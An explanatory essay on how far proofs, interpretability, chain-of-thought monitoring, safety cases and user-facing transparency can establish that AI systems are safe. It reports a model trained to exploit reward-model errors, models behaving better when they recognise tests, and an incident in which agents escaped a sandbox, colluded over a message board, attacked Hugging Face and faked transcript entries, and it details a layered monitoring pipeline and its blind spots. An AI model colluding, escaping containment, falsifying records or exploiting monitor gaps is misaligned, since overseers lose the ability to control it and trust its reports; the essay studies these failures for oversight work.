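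For a small network, a proof can take the place of understanding if there is enough computing power to try every input. As the number of inputs grows, this soon becomes impossible, and a proof may then be feasible only for someone who understands how the network works. People who later rely on the proof don't need that understanding, since a computer can check the proof for them.

### Can anyone specify safety in an open world?

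David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a much broader use of proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their systems would have a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into developing this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme.

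Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols rather than to the physical world, so engineers could at best get guarantees about rough approximations of the world. Proving that an AI won't cause the harms that worry people most, such as helping to design a dangerous virus, would require models of human biology far more detailed than any that exist.

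Today's verification tasks already show the gap between a model and the real system. One of the competition's benchmarks concerns the stability of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The verifiers analyze a small neural network that imitates a simplified, two-dimensional quadrotor, and one verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled all 80 tasks. But a proof that the controller keeps this imitation stable doesn't cover a gust of wind that the imitation leaves out. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a similar problem with a robot arm for removing space debris. The arm's engineers wrote 20 exact requirements and checked them with proofs and with monitors during operation. Some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical equipment.

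Specifications are just as hard to get right. Another benchmark concerns a network that recognises certain kinds of sentence, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human. Its designers want the network to give the same answer however a person words the question. They generated several rewordings of each sentence, converted each rewording into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The specification requires the network to label every point in the box correctly.

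A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The box may also contain points that don't correspond to any sentence, so a network can fail the specification without giving anyone a wrong answer. The winning program found violations in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but that count alone isn't enough to estimate how many real questions the network would get wrong.

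Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that a world model can give a range that includes the true value instead of an exact figure. The geofenced drone needed 40 metres to stop because it could slow down by 5 metres per second every second. If engineers know only that this figure lies between 4 and 6, they can assume 4 and have the drone start braking 50 metres from the fence. The guarantee then holds for the real drone as long as its braking stays within the range, which instruments can monitor during flight. The workshop report describes an underwater vehicle whose engineers treat uncertainty about currents in a similar way, recalculating where the vehicle could end up as it moves.

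This is a good reply for systems with a limited task. Electricity grids are a promising case because engineers know the equations for power flow. The competition includes networks that predict how to run a grid, and the winner settled 68 of 69 tasks about whether the predictions break the grid's limits by more than a small amount. Even there, the benchmark's designers acknowledge that the changes in demand they considered don't exactly match physical laws.

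On an ordinary street, a range wide enough to include everything that could happen may be too wide to be useful. Any pedestrian might suddenly step into the road, so a car guaranteed never to hit one could not drive past people on the pavement. If its designers assume that pedestrians usually stay where they are, the car can move, but the guarantee depends on that assumption. Noise in a network poses a similar difficulty, because a proof has to allow for the worst case unless we know what rules it out.

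Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI will help people write the world models. This could make larger models practical, but people would still have to check whether an AI-written model leaves out something important. Dickson's criticism therefore shows that in an open environment, a proof can relieve designers of the need to understand the network only if somebody understands the world well enough to judge the model. It doesn't show that proofs are useless outside a computer.

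### When the system is more capable than its verifier

The verification discussed so far has involved a fixed system and a property that people could write down. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could trust a successor that it designs to be more intelligent than itself. They compare a military drone with an AI general. Engineers might use existing methods to prove that a drone obeys certain rules of engagement. But a general running a whole war would invent strategies that the engineers had never considered, and rules written for familiar situations might not cover them.

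An agent can't approve a smarter successor by checking that its action in every situation would be good. If the agent could predict all those actions, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds greater than their own. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a smarter agent without predicting its individual actions.

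People can't predict the moves of a chess program that plays much better than they do, but they expect it to win because they know it searches for winning moves and searches well. For any system more capable than its verifier, evidence of its reliability has to come from how it makes decisions.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

An agent might seek this kind of confidence through formal logic. Suppose it proves statements in a system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules. It plans to build a successor that also uses T and carries out an action only after proving that the action is safe. The agent would like to argue as follows:

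1. The successor acts only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does is safe.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 limits the second step. A system like T, if it can express ordinary arithmetic, can prove "if T proves S, then S" only for statements S that it can already prove. This limit applies even though the agent relies on T for its own decisions.

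The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which means "if T proves L, then S". Suppose that T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, and from these two facts it proves S. This argument can be carried out within T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves S". Now suppose that T also proves "if T proves S, then S". Then T proves "if T proves L, then S", which is L. Since T proves L, it also proves S, by the first argument.

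If S is "this action is safe", the agent can trust its successor's proof of S only when T already proves S. The agent could find that proof itself for a particular action, but then it would be doing the successor's work. It can't get a general guarantee for actions it hasn't examined. If it made the second step part of T for every statement, T would prove all statements, including "this action is safe" for the most dangerous actions.

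The agent could trust a successor that uses a formal system T if its own system were stronger, consisting of T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true. But the successor would need to give a still weaker system to the agent it builds, and so on. Each generation could prove less than the one before, while designers want each generation to improve.

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that practical agents will have to reason with uncertainty instead of relying wholly on formal proofs. They report partial solutions, but find that many of the same obstacles appear in early attempts to combine logic with probability. The theorem means that trust in a smarter system needs some support from outside the formal system, but it doesn't make such trust irrational. Mathematicians trust the axioms of arithmetic although those axioms can't prove their own consistency.

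The successor could also submit a proof with every action, and a simple program could check the proof before allowing the action. The successor would then not have to be trusted in advance. The program would check each step itself, so it would not need to assume that everything T proves is true. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so a weak checker could supervise a much more capable system. But every action would have to wait for its proof, and the proof would show only that the action is safe according to the specification and the world model.

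## How much can designers see inside today's most capable models?

Checking a proof that each action is safe works only if somebody has specified which actions are safe. Nobody has such a specification for a large language model that writes code, uses the internet and works for days without supervision. The companies that build these models judge them by their test results, activations, chain of thought and records of what they did. Even people who have spent years trying to interpret neural networks disagree about how much this evidence can establish.

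### What interpretability can promise

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that many of the risks of AI come from its opacity. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it produced those words, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. Developers therefore struggle to rule out harmful behaviour they never intended. They can also find jailbreaks, tricks that bypass a model's safeguards, only by trying them out.

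Behavioural tests are especially weak against deception. Amodei compares them to asking people whether they are terrorists, which might tell you something but is obviously unreliable. Opacity also makes it hard to find out whether the danger of deception is real. Amodei wrote that since nobody could catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts outside artificial experiments, some people found the theoretical arguments for the danger completely convincing and others laughable.

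Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would find a wide range of flaws in a model. Developers would then retrain the model and scan it again to check whether the retraining had worked. He was ready to bet that such a scan would exist within five to ten years. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

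Even a scan that met this goal would leave some doubt. Suppose one new model in five has a serious hidden flaw, and the scan finds 90% of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' theorem, a model that passes still has a 2.4% chance of having one. To reduce that chance to one in a million, the scan could miss only about four flaws in a million. Researchers could hardly measure such a low rate, because they would need a vast number of models with known flaws.

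Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once had a similarly ambitious vision. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, writes that Nanda now thinks it is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

Sceptics of this kind accept that a deceptive model could behave perfectly in every test, but they think looking inside the model has equally serious problems. Because a network spreads each concept over many units, most single units respond to a jumble of unrelated things. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which describes the activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hesitation and one for music that expresses discontent. Amodei thinks even a small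 model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case researchers had found at most about 3% of them.

Finding a flaw is much easier than showing that there isn't one. If researchers find a feature for deceiving users and show that it changes the model's answers, they have found a flaw. If they don't find such a feature, it might be among the ones they missed. Researchers also have no independent record of a network's computation to check their explanations against. And a capable model might learn to hide its intentions from whatever method people use to look for them.

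One reply is that if developers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a system from that part alone, leaving out any deception in the rest. They wouldn't have to prove they had missed nothing. The idea is attractive because it replaces a question about safety with one about performance, which is easier to test.

However, today's explanations fall far short of 99.9%. Some researchers estimate that even the best explain only 20–50% of the small parts of a network they cover. A feature's label may also omit information carried by the feature's exact strength, so even the part counted as understood could contain something nobody understands. And thousands of simple habits that each make sense alone might combine in unexpected ways, as with the 100,000 clear rules.

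The two camps agree more about what to do next. Amodei says that interpretability isn't all-or-nothing, since every advance helps people diagnose more problems. The sceptics want to use it as one layer of protection among several, where it can be valuable even if it is no more accurate than behavioural tests, as long as it catches different problems. The camps disagree mainly about whether a scan that finds no problems could ever justify great confidence by itself.

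### Searching for a hidden objective

Amodei mentions an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published it in March 2025. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the programs that score answers during training. For example, the model had learnt that these programs give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong.

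Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

The result suggests that access helps, but with only four teams and one failure, there was a one in four chance that the team without access would be the one to fail even if access made no difference. The experiment also doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, because the fourth team had neither. A team can learn something about a model by finding a suspicious document in its training data, without understanding how the network works. Amodei says only that some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools.

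The teams also knew that the model might well have something wrong with it, and people had designed the flaw. An auditor of a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The experiment shows that auditors can sometimes find a hidden objective, but it gives little idea of how many they would miss.

### Clues instead of complete explanations

Researchers can also change how strongly a feature is active and observe the effect on the model's output. Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. This showed that the feature influenced what the model wrote, whereas seeing it active when the bridge came up would have shown only a correlation.

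Researchers can also trace how features affect one another. Amodei reports that when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which leads to "Austin". If this explanation is right, replacing "Texas" with "California" partway through should make the model answer "Sacramento". But when Amodei wrote, researchers had traced only a small number of such circuits by hand, and he expects a model to contain millions.

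DeepMind's team has become less hopeful about sparse autoencoders. In the discussion *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Joshua Clymer asked Nanda whether the team had given up on them, and Nanda answered "Basically". The team had found that a simpler tool, the probe, was better at recognising harmful requests.

A probe is a single-layer network that takes a larger network's activations as inputs and raises a flag if their weighted total passes a threshold. Researchers run examples labelled harmful or harmless through the larger network, then choose the probe's weights to separate the two groups as well as possible. A probe takes so little computation that a company can run it all the time. It requires access to the activations but hardly any understanding of how the larger network works. If all the harmful examples happened to be in capital letters, the probe might learn to detect capital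 letters, and its designers might not notice.

Tools like these can also improve behavioural tests. To check whether a model is behaving well because it recognises a test, researchers can look for the internal pattern associated with that recognition, suppress it and run the test again. Anthropic's researchers tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that the model misbehaved more often in some tests. They learned that its good results depended partly on recognising the test, even though they had no complete explanation of the model.

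In the pragmatic approach, engineers treat an internal finding as a hypothesis they can check in other ways. This partly avoids the problem of explanations that fit the evidence equally well, because engineers can test what each one predicts. But they give up hope of showing that a model contains nothing dangerous.

### What the chain of thought leaves out

A model's chain of thought is much easier to read than its activations because it is mostly ordinary language. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that cheats is more monitorable if it first writes that it is going to.

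In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models mention what influenced their answers when they write out their reasoning. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a complete account of its reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

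If a model's chain of thought mentions only 25% of the hints that influence its answers, the absence of a mention is weak evidence that a hint had no influence. Suppose a monitor initially puts the chance that a hint influenced the answer at 50%. If the model never mentions hints that had no influence, finding no mention lowers that chance only to about 43%.

The chain of thought may reveal more about more dangerous behaviour than the experiment suggests. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but in a task at the limit of its abilities it probably has to write down intermediate results and use them later, as most people do in long division. A monitor is therefore more likely to notice a long and difficult plan than a slight bias.

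This readability may not last. In a July 2025 paper, Tomek Korbak and many other researchers called it a fragile opportunity. If developers reward only correct final answers, nothing stops the text from drifting into a shorthand that people can't follow. If they reward a chain of thought for looking good, the model may learn to write more acceptable text without behaving any better. Future models might also do most of their reasoning in activations and write little of it down.

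OpenAI tries not to use the chain of thought when it rewards models. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on a community website, the company disclosed in May 2026 that some training runs had accidentally used it in this way, affecting several models in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI said it found no clear signs that these models had become harder to monitor, and asked three outside organisations to review its analysis. A model's designers can evidently damage one of their best sources of evidence about it without noticing at the time.

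### The Hugging Face inquiry

The most thorough public test of what people can learn from a model's written reasoning came after a failure. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and retrieve a string of text, the flag, as proof. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way.

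About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files through a shared message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated for six days at OpenAI and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought.

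The transcripts showed that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had reported in July that they seemed to be stealing the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

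Nobody could have learned this from the break-in alone, since a search for answers and a search for information about the scorer could look the same from outside. The difference matters for preventing another attack. Keeping answers off the internet might stop an agent that wants to steal them, but it wouldn't stop one that already has them and wants to know how someone will check them.

The transcripts also help explain why so many agents joined in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. In their reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

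Cotra, a specialist who had followed the news, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had seen reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other. She thought these might be a garbled account of something more ordinary, such as an agent's summaries of its own work, and was surprised that the records showed several active communication systems.

But stated reasons don't explain how training produced this behaviour. About 95% of the agents were copies of one research model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, so the investigators couldn't run new tests on it. The terms of the inquiry also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another, but the investigators couldn't check this. According to The Decoder, METR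 wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 earlier incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions.

### Relying on AI to read the records

The investigators could read only a tiny part of the evidence themselves. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes, each about three-quarters of an English word on average. If transcripts averaged two million tokens, the whole set would contain about two billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to finish it.

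They therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked as much as they could. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators noticed some of these errors only after a while, and they expect others remain.

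The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, but the agent summarising the case didn't make clear that this behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another agent suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents had approved the plan.

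GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack and made up about 5% of the agents. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have caught a lie. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks that will probably change. In a post about the inquiry, Greenblatt wrote that there are no good ways to understand or oversee the activity and aims of AI "swarms".

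The records also had gaps. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had faked. The investigators found only fakes that were small experiments and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

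OpenAI also limited what the investigators could study. It set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals noted in the report, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

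The main findings about motive seem fairly secure despite these problems, because the evidence for them comes from many agents' messages and reasoning, and the investigators read some of the key passages themselves. The investigators are less confident in individual anecdotes and in their overall impression of how well the agents coordinated. A few clear examples are enough to show that agents cheated. It would be harder for a company to show that nothing similar had happened in another set of transcripts, because it would have to trust the AI that read the transcripts its staff had not.

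### Catching a problem while it happens

All this evidence existed before the inquiry, but according to The Indian Express, the agents hacked through systems for two months without anyone realising. The attack came from an evaluation, while OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its models and on its main training runs. OpenAI explained in August that it had considered these the areas of highest risk.

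OpenAI then extended its monitoring to more of the work in which models use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

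By late October the system had several stages, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes as follows:

1. Probes scan a model's activations and flag anything that might be a problem. The system also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes didn't flag.
2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent reasoning and use of tools, looking for deception or unauthorised actions.
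3. If the reviewer is suspicious, an investigating agent examines the available transcripts and reconstructs what happened.
4. People investigate if there seems to be a real problem.

OpenAI skips the probes and uses the reviewing model directly for its most important training runs and for its employees' sessions with Codex, its programming agent.

OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much dangerous activity as possible, which produces false alarms. Suppose one piece of activity in 10,000 is dangerous, and a probe flags 95% of dangerous pieces and 5% of harmless ones. Then only about one flag in 500 will be correct. That is too many false alarms for people to handle, but the probe still lets the company limit the more expensive stages to about a twentieth of the activity.

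The random sample helps most with repeated problems. If the probes miss a kind of misbehaviour that occurs in 50 separate pieces of activity, the reviewer has about a 92% chance of receiving at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A single disastrous action that the probes miss has only a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer, and the review might come too late.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had expanded the system because of this incident, so this result doesn't show how well it would handle an unfamiliar one.

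An incident in September provides better evidence. During training, a model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into the alert three minutes later. But this is a single case reported by the company itself, and nobody can count the incidents the system missed.

Records can also help designers repair a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's behaviour on long tasks and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

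Designers can take all of these steps without knowing which weights caused the failures, which counts against the strict version of the claim that they can't fix a system without understanding it. But afterward they know only that the model does better on the new tests and in use. They can't tell whether they removed the cause of the failures or fixed only the cases they had seen.

### What developers' safety cases ask for

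A safety case brings such evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long written safety cases for hazardous industries, and AI developers have recently taken up the idea.

In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of possible safety cases for advanced AI. It wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. It considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible".

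OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models behave in complex new ways. The guidelines cover training but not the use of a model inside or outside the company. They ask for several kinds of protection:

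| Aim | Examples of what OpenAI recommends | What designers need to see or know |
|---|---|---|
| Train models to behave as intended | Remove tasks that reward cheating; penalise attempts to exploit the test environment | The tasks, and what counts as cheating |
| Keep tests and monitoring informative | Track how often models recognise tests; hide the chain of thought from automated graders | Signs of recognition; a readable chain of thought |
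| Contain the model | Have models attack the sandbox and the systems around it to find weaknesses | How the sandbox and the network work |
| Monitor the model | Keep records that nobody can alter; pause a run automatically after a serious alert | The model's actions and reasoning |

To follow the guidelines, designers need to understand the sandbox, much as the drone's engineers needed to understand the geofence. They also need access to the model's activity and a chain of thought that remains readable. The guidelines therefore depend on some kinds of transparency, but they don't require designers to explain how the model's weights produce its behaviour.

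A single event could defeat several of these protections. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also gained access to some of OpenAI's computers, and the investigators couldn't rule out that agents had altered some of the records afterwards. Agents that escape containment could therefore undermine monitoring too. Records that nobody can alter are meant to prevent this. A monitor that depends on the chain of thought would also miss whatever the model doesn't write down, even if many models reviewed the chain of thought.

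By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process. *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most capable models without live internet access.

Customers, however, want agents that can use the internet and work on their files. As OpenAI gives a model more access, it relies less on the sandbox and more on the model's alignment, or tendency to act as people intend, along with controls in the surrounding system. OpenAI's evidence for alignment comes largely from tests and monitoring. If a model behaves well in training only because it recognises that it is being watched, this evidence could mislead just when the company begins to depend on it. Understanding the mechanism behind the good behaviour could help most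 here, by showing why it should continue under new conditions.

Without that understanding, it is hard to see how anyone could calculate the upper limit on risk that Anthropic had in mind. Developers would need to know how often each protection fails and how often several fail together, which they can't learn from a few incidents. OpenAI instead judges at each stage whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access. An internal advisory group may review that judgement, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

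## Does transparency to users make a system more reliable?

Many autonomous systems work with a person who can accept their advice, overrule it or take control. The person and the machine then form one system, which can fail even if the machine works as its designers intended. A driver may look away because she thinks the car can handle a junction when it can't, or grab the wheel just as the car is about to brake safely. If users could tell what the machine was doing and why, they might make fewer such mistakes. This argument is separate from the one for transparency to designers, because users could benefit from a good display whether or not the designers understand the mechanism behind it.

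### How much should users trust a machine?

*Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cares for elderly people. A patient who is afraid of the robot may refuse to use it and miss her medicine. A patient who trusts it too much may keep relying on it after it has broken down. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a machine for what it can do and know what it can't do.

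*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions while a computer advised them. The advice was right about 87% of the time, but the students followed it only 71% of the time. If each choice were between left and right, and the students couldn't tell good advice from bad, they would choose correctly in about 66% of cases (0.71 × 0.87 + 0.29 × 0.13), compared with 87% if they always followed the advice.

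Following the aid's advice only as often as the aid is right would not be enough either. Students who followed a random 87% of the advice would be right only 77% of the time. To do better than the aid, they have to reject its advice mainly when it is wrong, so they need to know something about the particular case as well as the aid's average performance.

The students rejected some of the advice for a poor reason. They had learnt the navigation rule that a ship giving way should pass behind the other ship, which in this task meant turning right. They followed 89% of the recommendations to turn right but only 63% of those to turn left, and the ships passed closer together as a result.

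### The Boeing 737 MAX

Hiding a machine's actions from its users can be disastrous. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, examine what the pilots could see of the software involved. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier models, mounted further forward and higher on the wings, which made it easier to raise the nose too steeply and risk a stall. So Boeing added a program, MCAS, that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high.

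On both flights the sensor was faulty, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots had to counteract it by hand, but the flight manual and their training on the new model had not mentioned MCAS. The cockpit also had no indicator to show when it was acting. Boeing had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, but later merged it with the warning for another system. Minutes of a company meeting include a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact".

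MCAS was conventional software, and its designers could see how it worked. That didn't help the pilots, and it didn't stop the designers from wrongly assuming that MCAS would never need a pilot to intervene.

Even so, Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that users should see everything. They distinguish "seeing-into" transparency, which shows users what the automation is doing, from "seeing-through" transparency, which hides the automation so well that users seem to act directly on the task. Electronic stability control, which helps stop cars from skidding, is an example of the second and saves thousands of lives a year. A driver in a skid would have little time to read an explanation. Skraaning and colleagues also leave open whether a hidden MCAS could have been safe if it had compared several sensors. If users never have to intervene, they may not need to see the automation, but somebody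 has to show that it will work without them.

### Different levels for different people

Ethics guidelines for AI mention transparency more often than any other principle, but usually define it vaguely. The roboticist Alan Winfield argued in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017) that people should always be able to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. He added that an elderly person doesn't need to understand her care robot as well as the engineer who repairs it does. Winfield chaired the group that developed this idea into the engineering standard IEEE 7001-2021.

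Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft. It grades a system from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that anyone could achieve) for each of five groups. At each level, an assessor checks whether the system or its makers provide a particular thing. Some of the requirements are:

| Group | A lower level | A higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual explains how the robot behaves (1) | The robot answers "what would you do if…?" (4) |
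| The public | The robot identifies itself as a machine (1) | People can find out what data it stores and why (2) |
| Safety certifiers | The makers describe the system and how they validated it (2) | They also supply a simulation of it (3) |
| Accident investigators | A device records the robot's surroundings (1) | A log also gives the reasons for its main decisions (4) |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | The maker has certified quality management (1) | The maker keeps full records of its quality and ethics processes (4) |

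At level 3 for users, a robot has to answer "why did you just do that?" A record of its last decision could be enough. At level 4, it has to answer questions about situations that have not happened, such as "what would you do if I fell down?" An engineer could make the robot do this without understanding its controller, by simulating a fall and recording what the controller does, but the answer would be only as accurate as the simulation.

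The five groups don't include designers. Winfield and colleagues expect designers to use the standard, but they don't grade how well designers understand their own system. Some requirements, such as the log of reasons for investigators, can only be met with access to the system's inner workings.

A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a user manual can be enough. Winfield and colleagues therefore want makers to report the level for each group instead of just calling a robot compliant. Even a high level shows only that a feature exists, and experiments are needed to test whether the feature helps people use the robot better.

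### What happened when people saw more

Theodorou and colleagues built a display called ABOD3, which shows a robot's plan as a diagram and highlights each part as the robot uses it. In experiments published in 2017, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson asked people to watch a small robot, either on video or in person, and then explain what it was doing. Some also saw the display. In the video experiment, people who saw the display scored nearly twice as high for the accuracy of their explanations as people who saw only the robot. They were also more likely to say that the robot was "thinking", so a display can help people understand what a machine does while encouraging a doubtful idea of what it is. The experiments didn't test whether observers would know when to intervene.

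*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports a more demanding test, consisting of three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant control room. In two of the experiments, displays showed what controllers, interlocks that block certain actions, and other automatic devices on individual parts of the plant were doing. The displays appeared to improve the crews' performance. In the other experiment, software carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, but the benefit did not appear.

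One possible reason is that a controller for a single component has little to show, while software carrying out a procedure has goals, steps and conditions that a crew must follow alongside the plant. The result matters for AI agents because they are more like this software than a single-component controller. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes legibility and human oversight among ten principles for managing AI agents. The control-room experiments suggest that designers should test whether a display helps people oversee an agent.

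Pharmer and colleagues returned to the ship task with 72 students. Their aid gave each possible turn a penalty between 0 and 1 for how close the ships would come to each other, another for how far the ship would leave its course, and a third for breaking the navigation rules. It then recommended the turn with the lowest total. In four of the 32 cases that required a turn, it gave the wrong direction. The students knew beforehand which factors the aid used. They followed its advice more often than the students in the earlier experiment and steered more safely.

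But Pharmer and colleagues had changed the aid as well as the instructions. The earlier version ignored the navigation rules, so its advice conflicted with them more often. The new students may have followed the aid more because its advice agreed with what they had learnt, whether or not anyone had explained the aid to them.

In a further experiment, half of the participants also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation, but this didn't help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) also reports no benefit from confidence ratings, even though fuller information about the automation made people more accurate and faster. Confidence ratings may not help because they rarely give people a reason to choose differently. If an aid is only 60% confident that left is correct, a user who knows nothing else should still turn left. To overrule it sensibly, she needs information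 that the aid lacks, or a way of spotting its mistakes.

### What the reviews found

Reviews of this research reach different conclusions. Pharmer and colleagues report that a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues combined the results of many experiments and found that transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation and moderately improved their speed. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

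Skraaning and colleagues were also unconvinced by the evidence for the leading design model, which the US military developed for people who supervise robots and other computer agents. Under this model, a display should show the agent's goals, its reasons and the results it expects. Some experiments found better performance or more appropriate trust, but the effects on workload and situational awareness were weak or inconsistent. Researchers had also assigned the same kind of information to different levels of the model in different displays. If one display shows a robot's route and another shows its reasons for choosing it, the average of their effects is a poor guide to the effect of either display.

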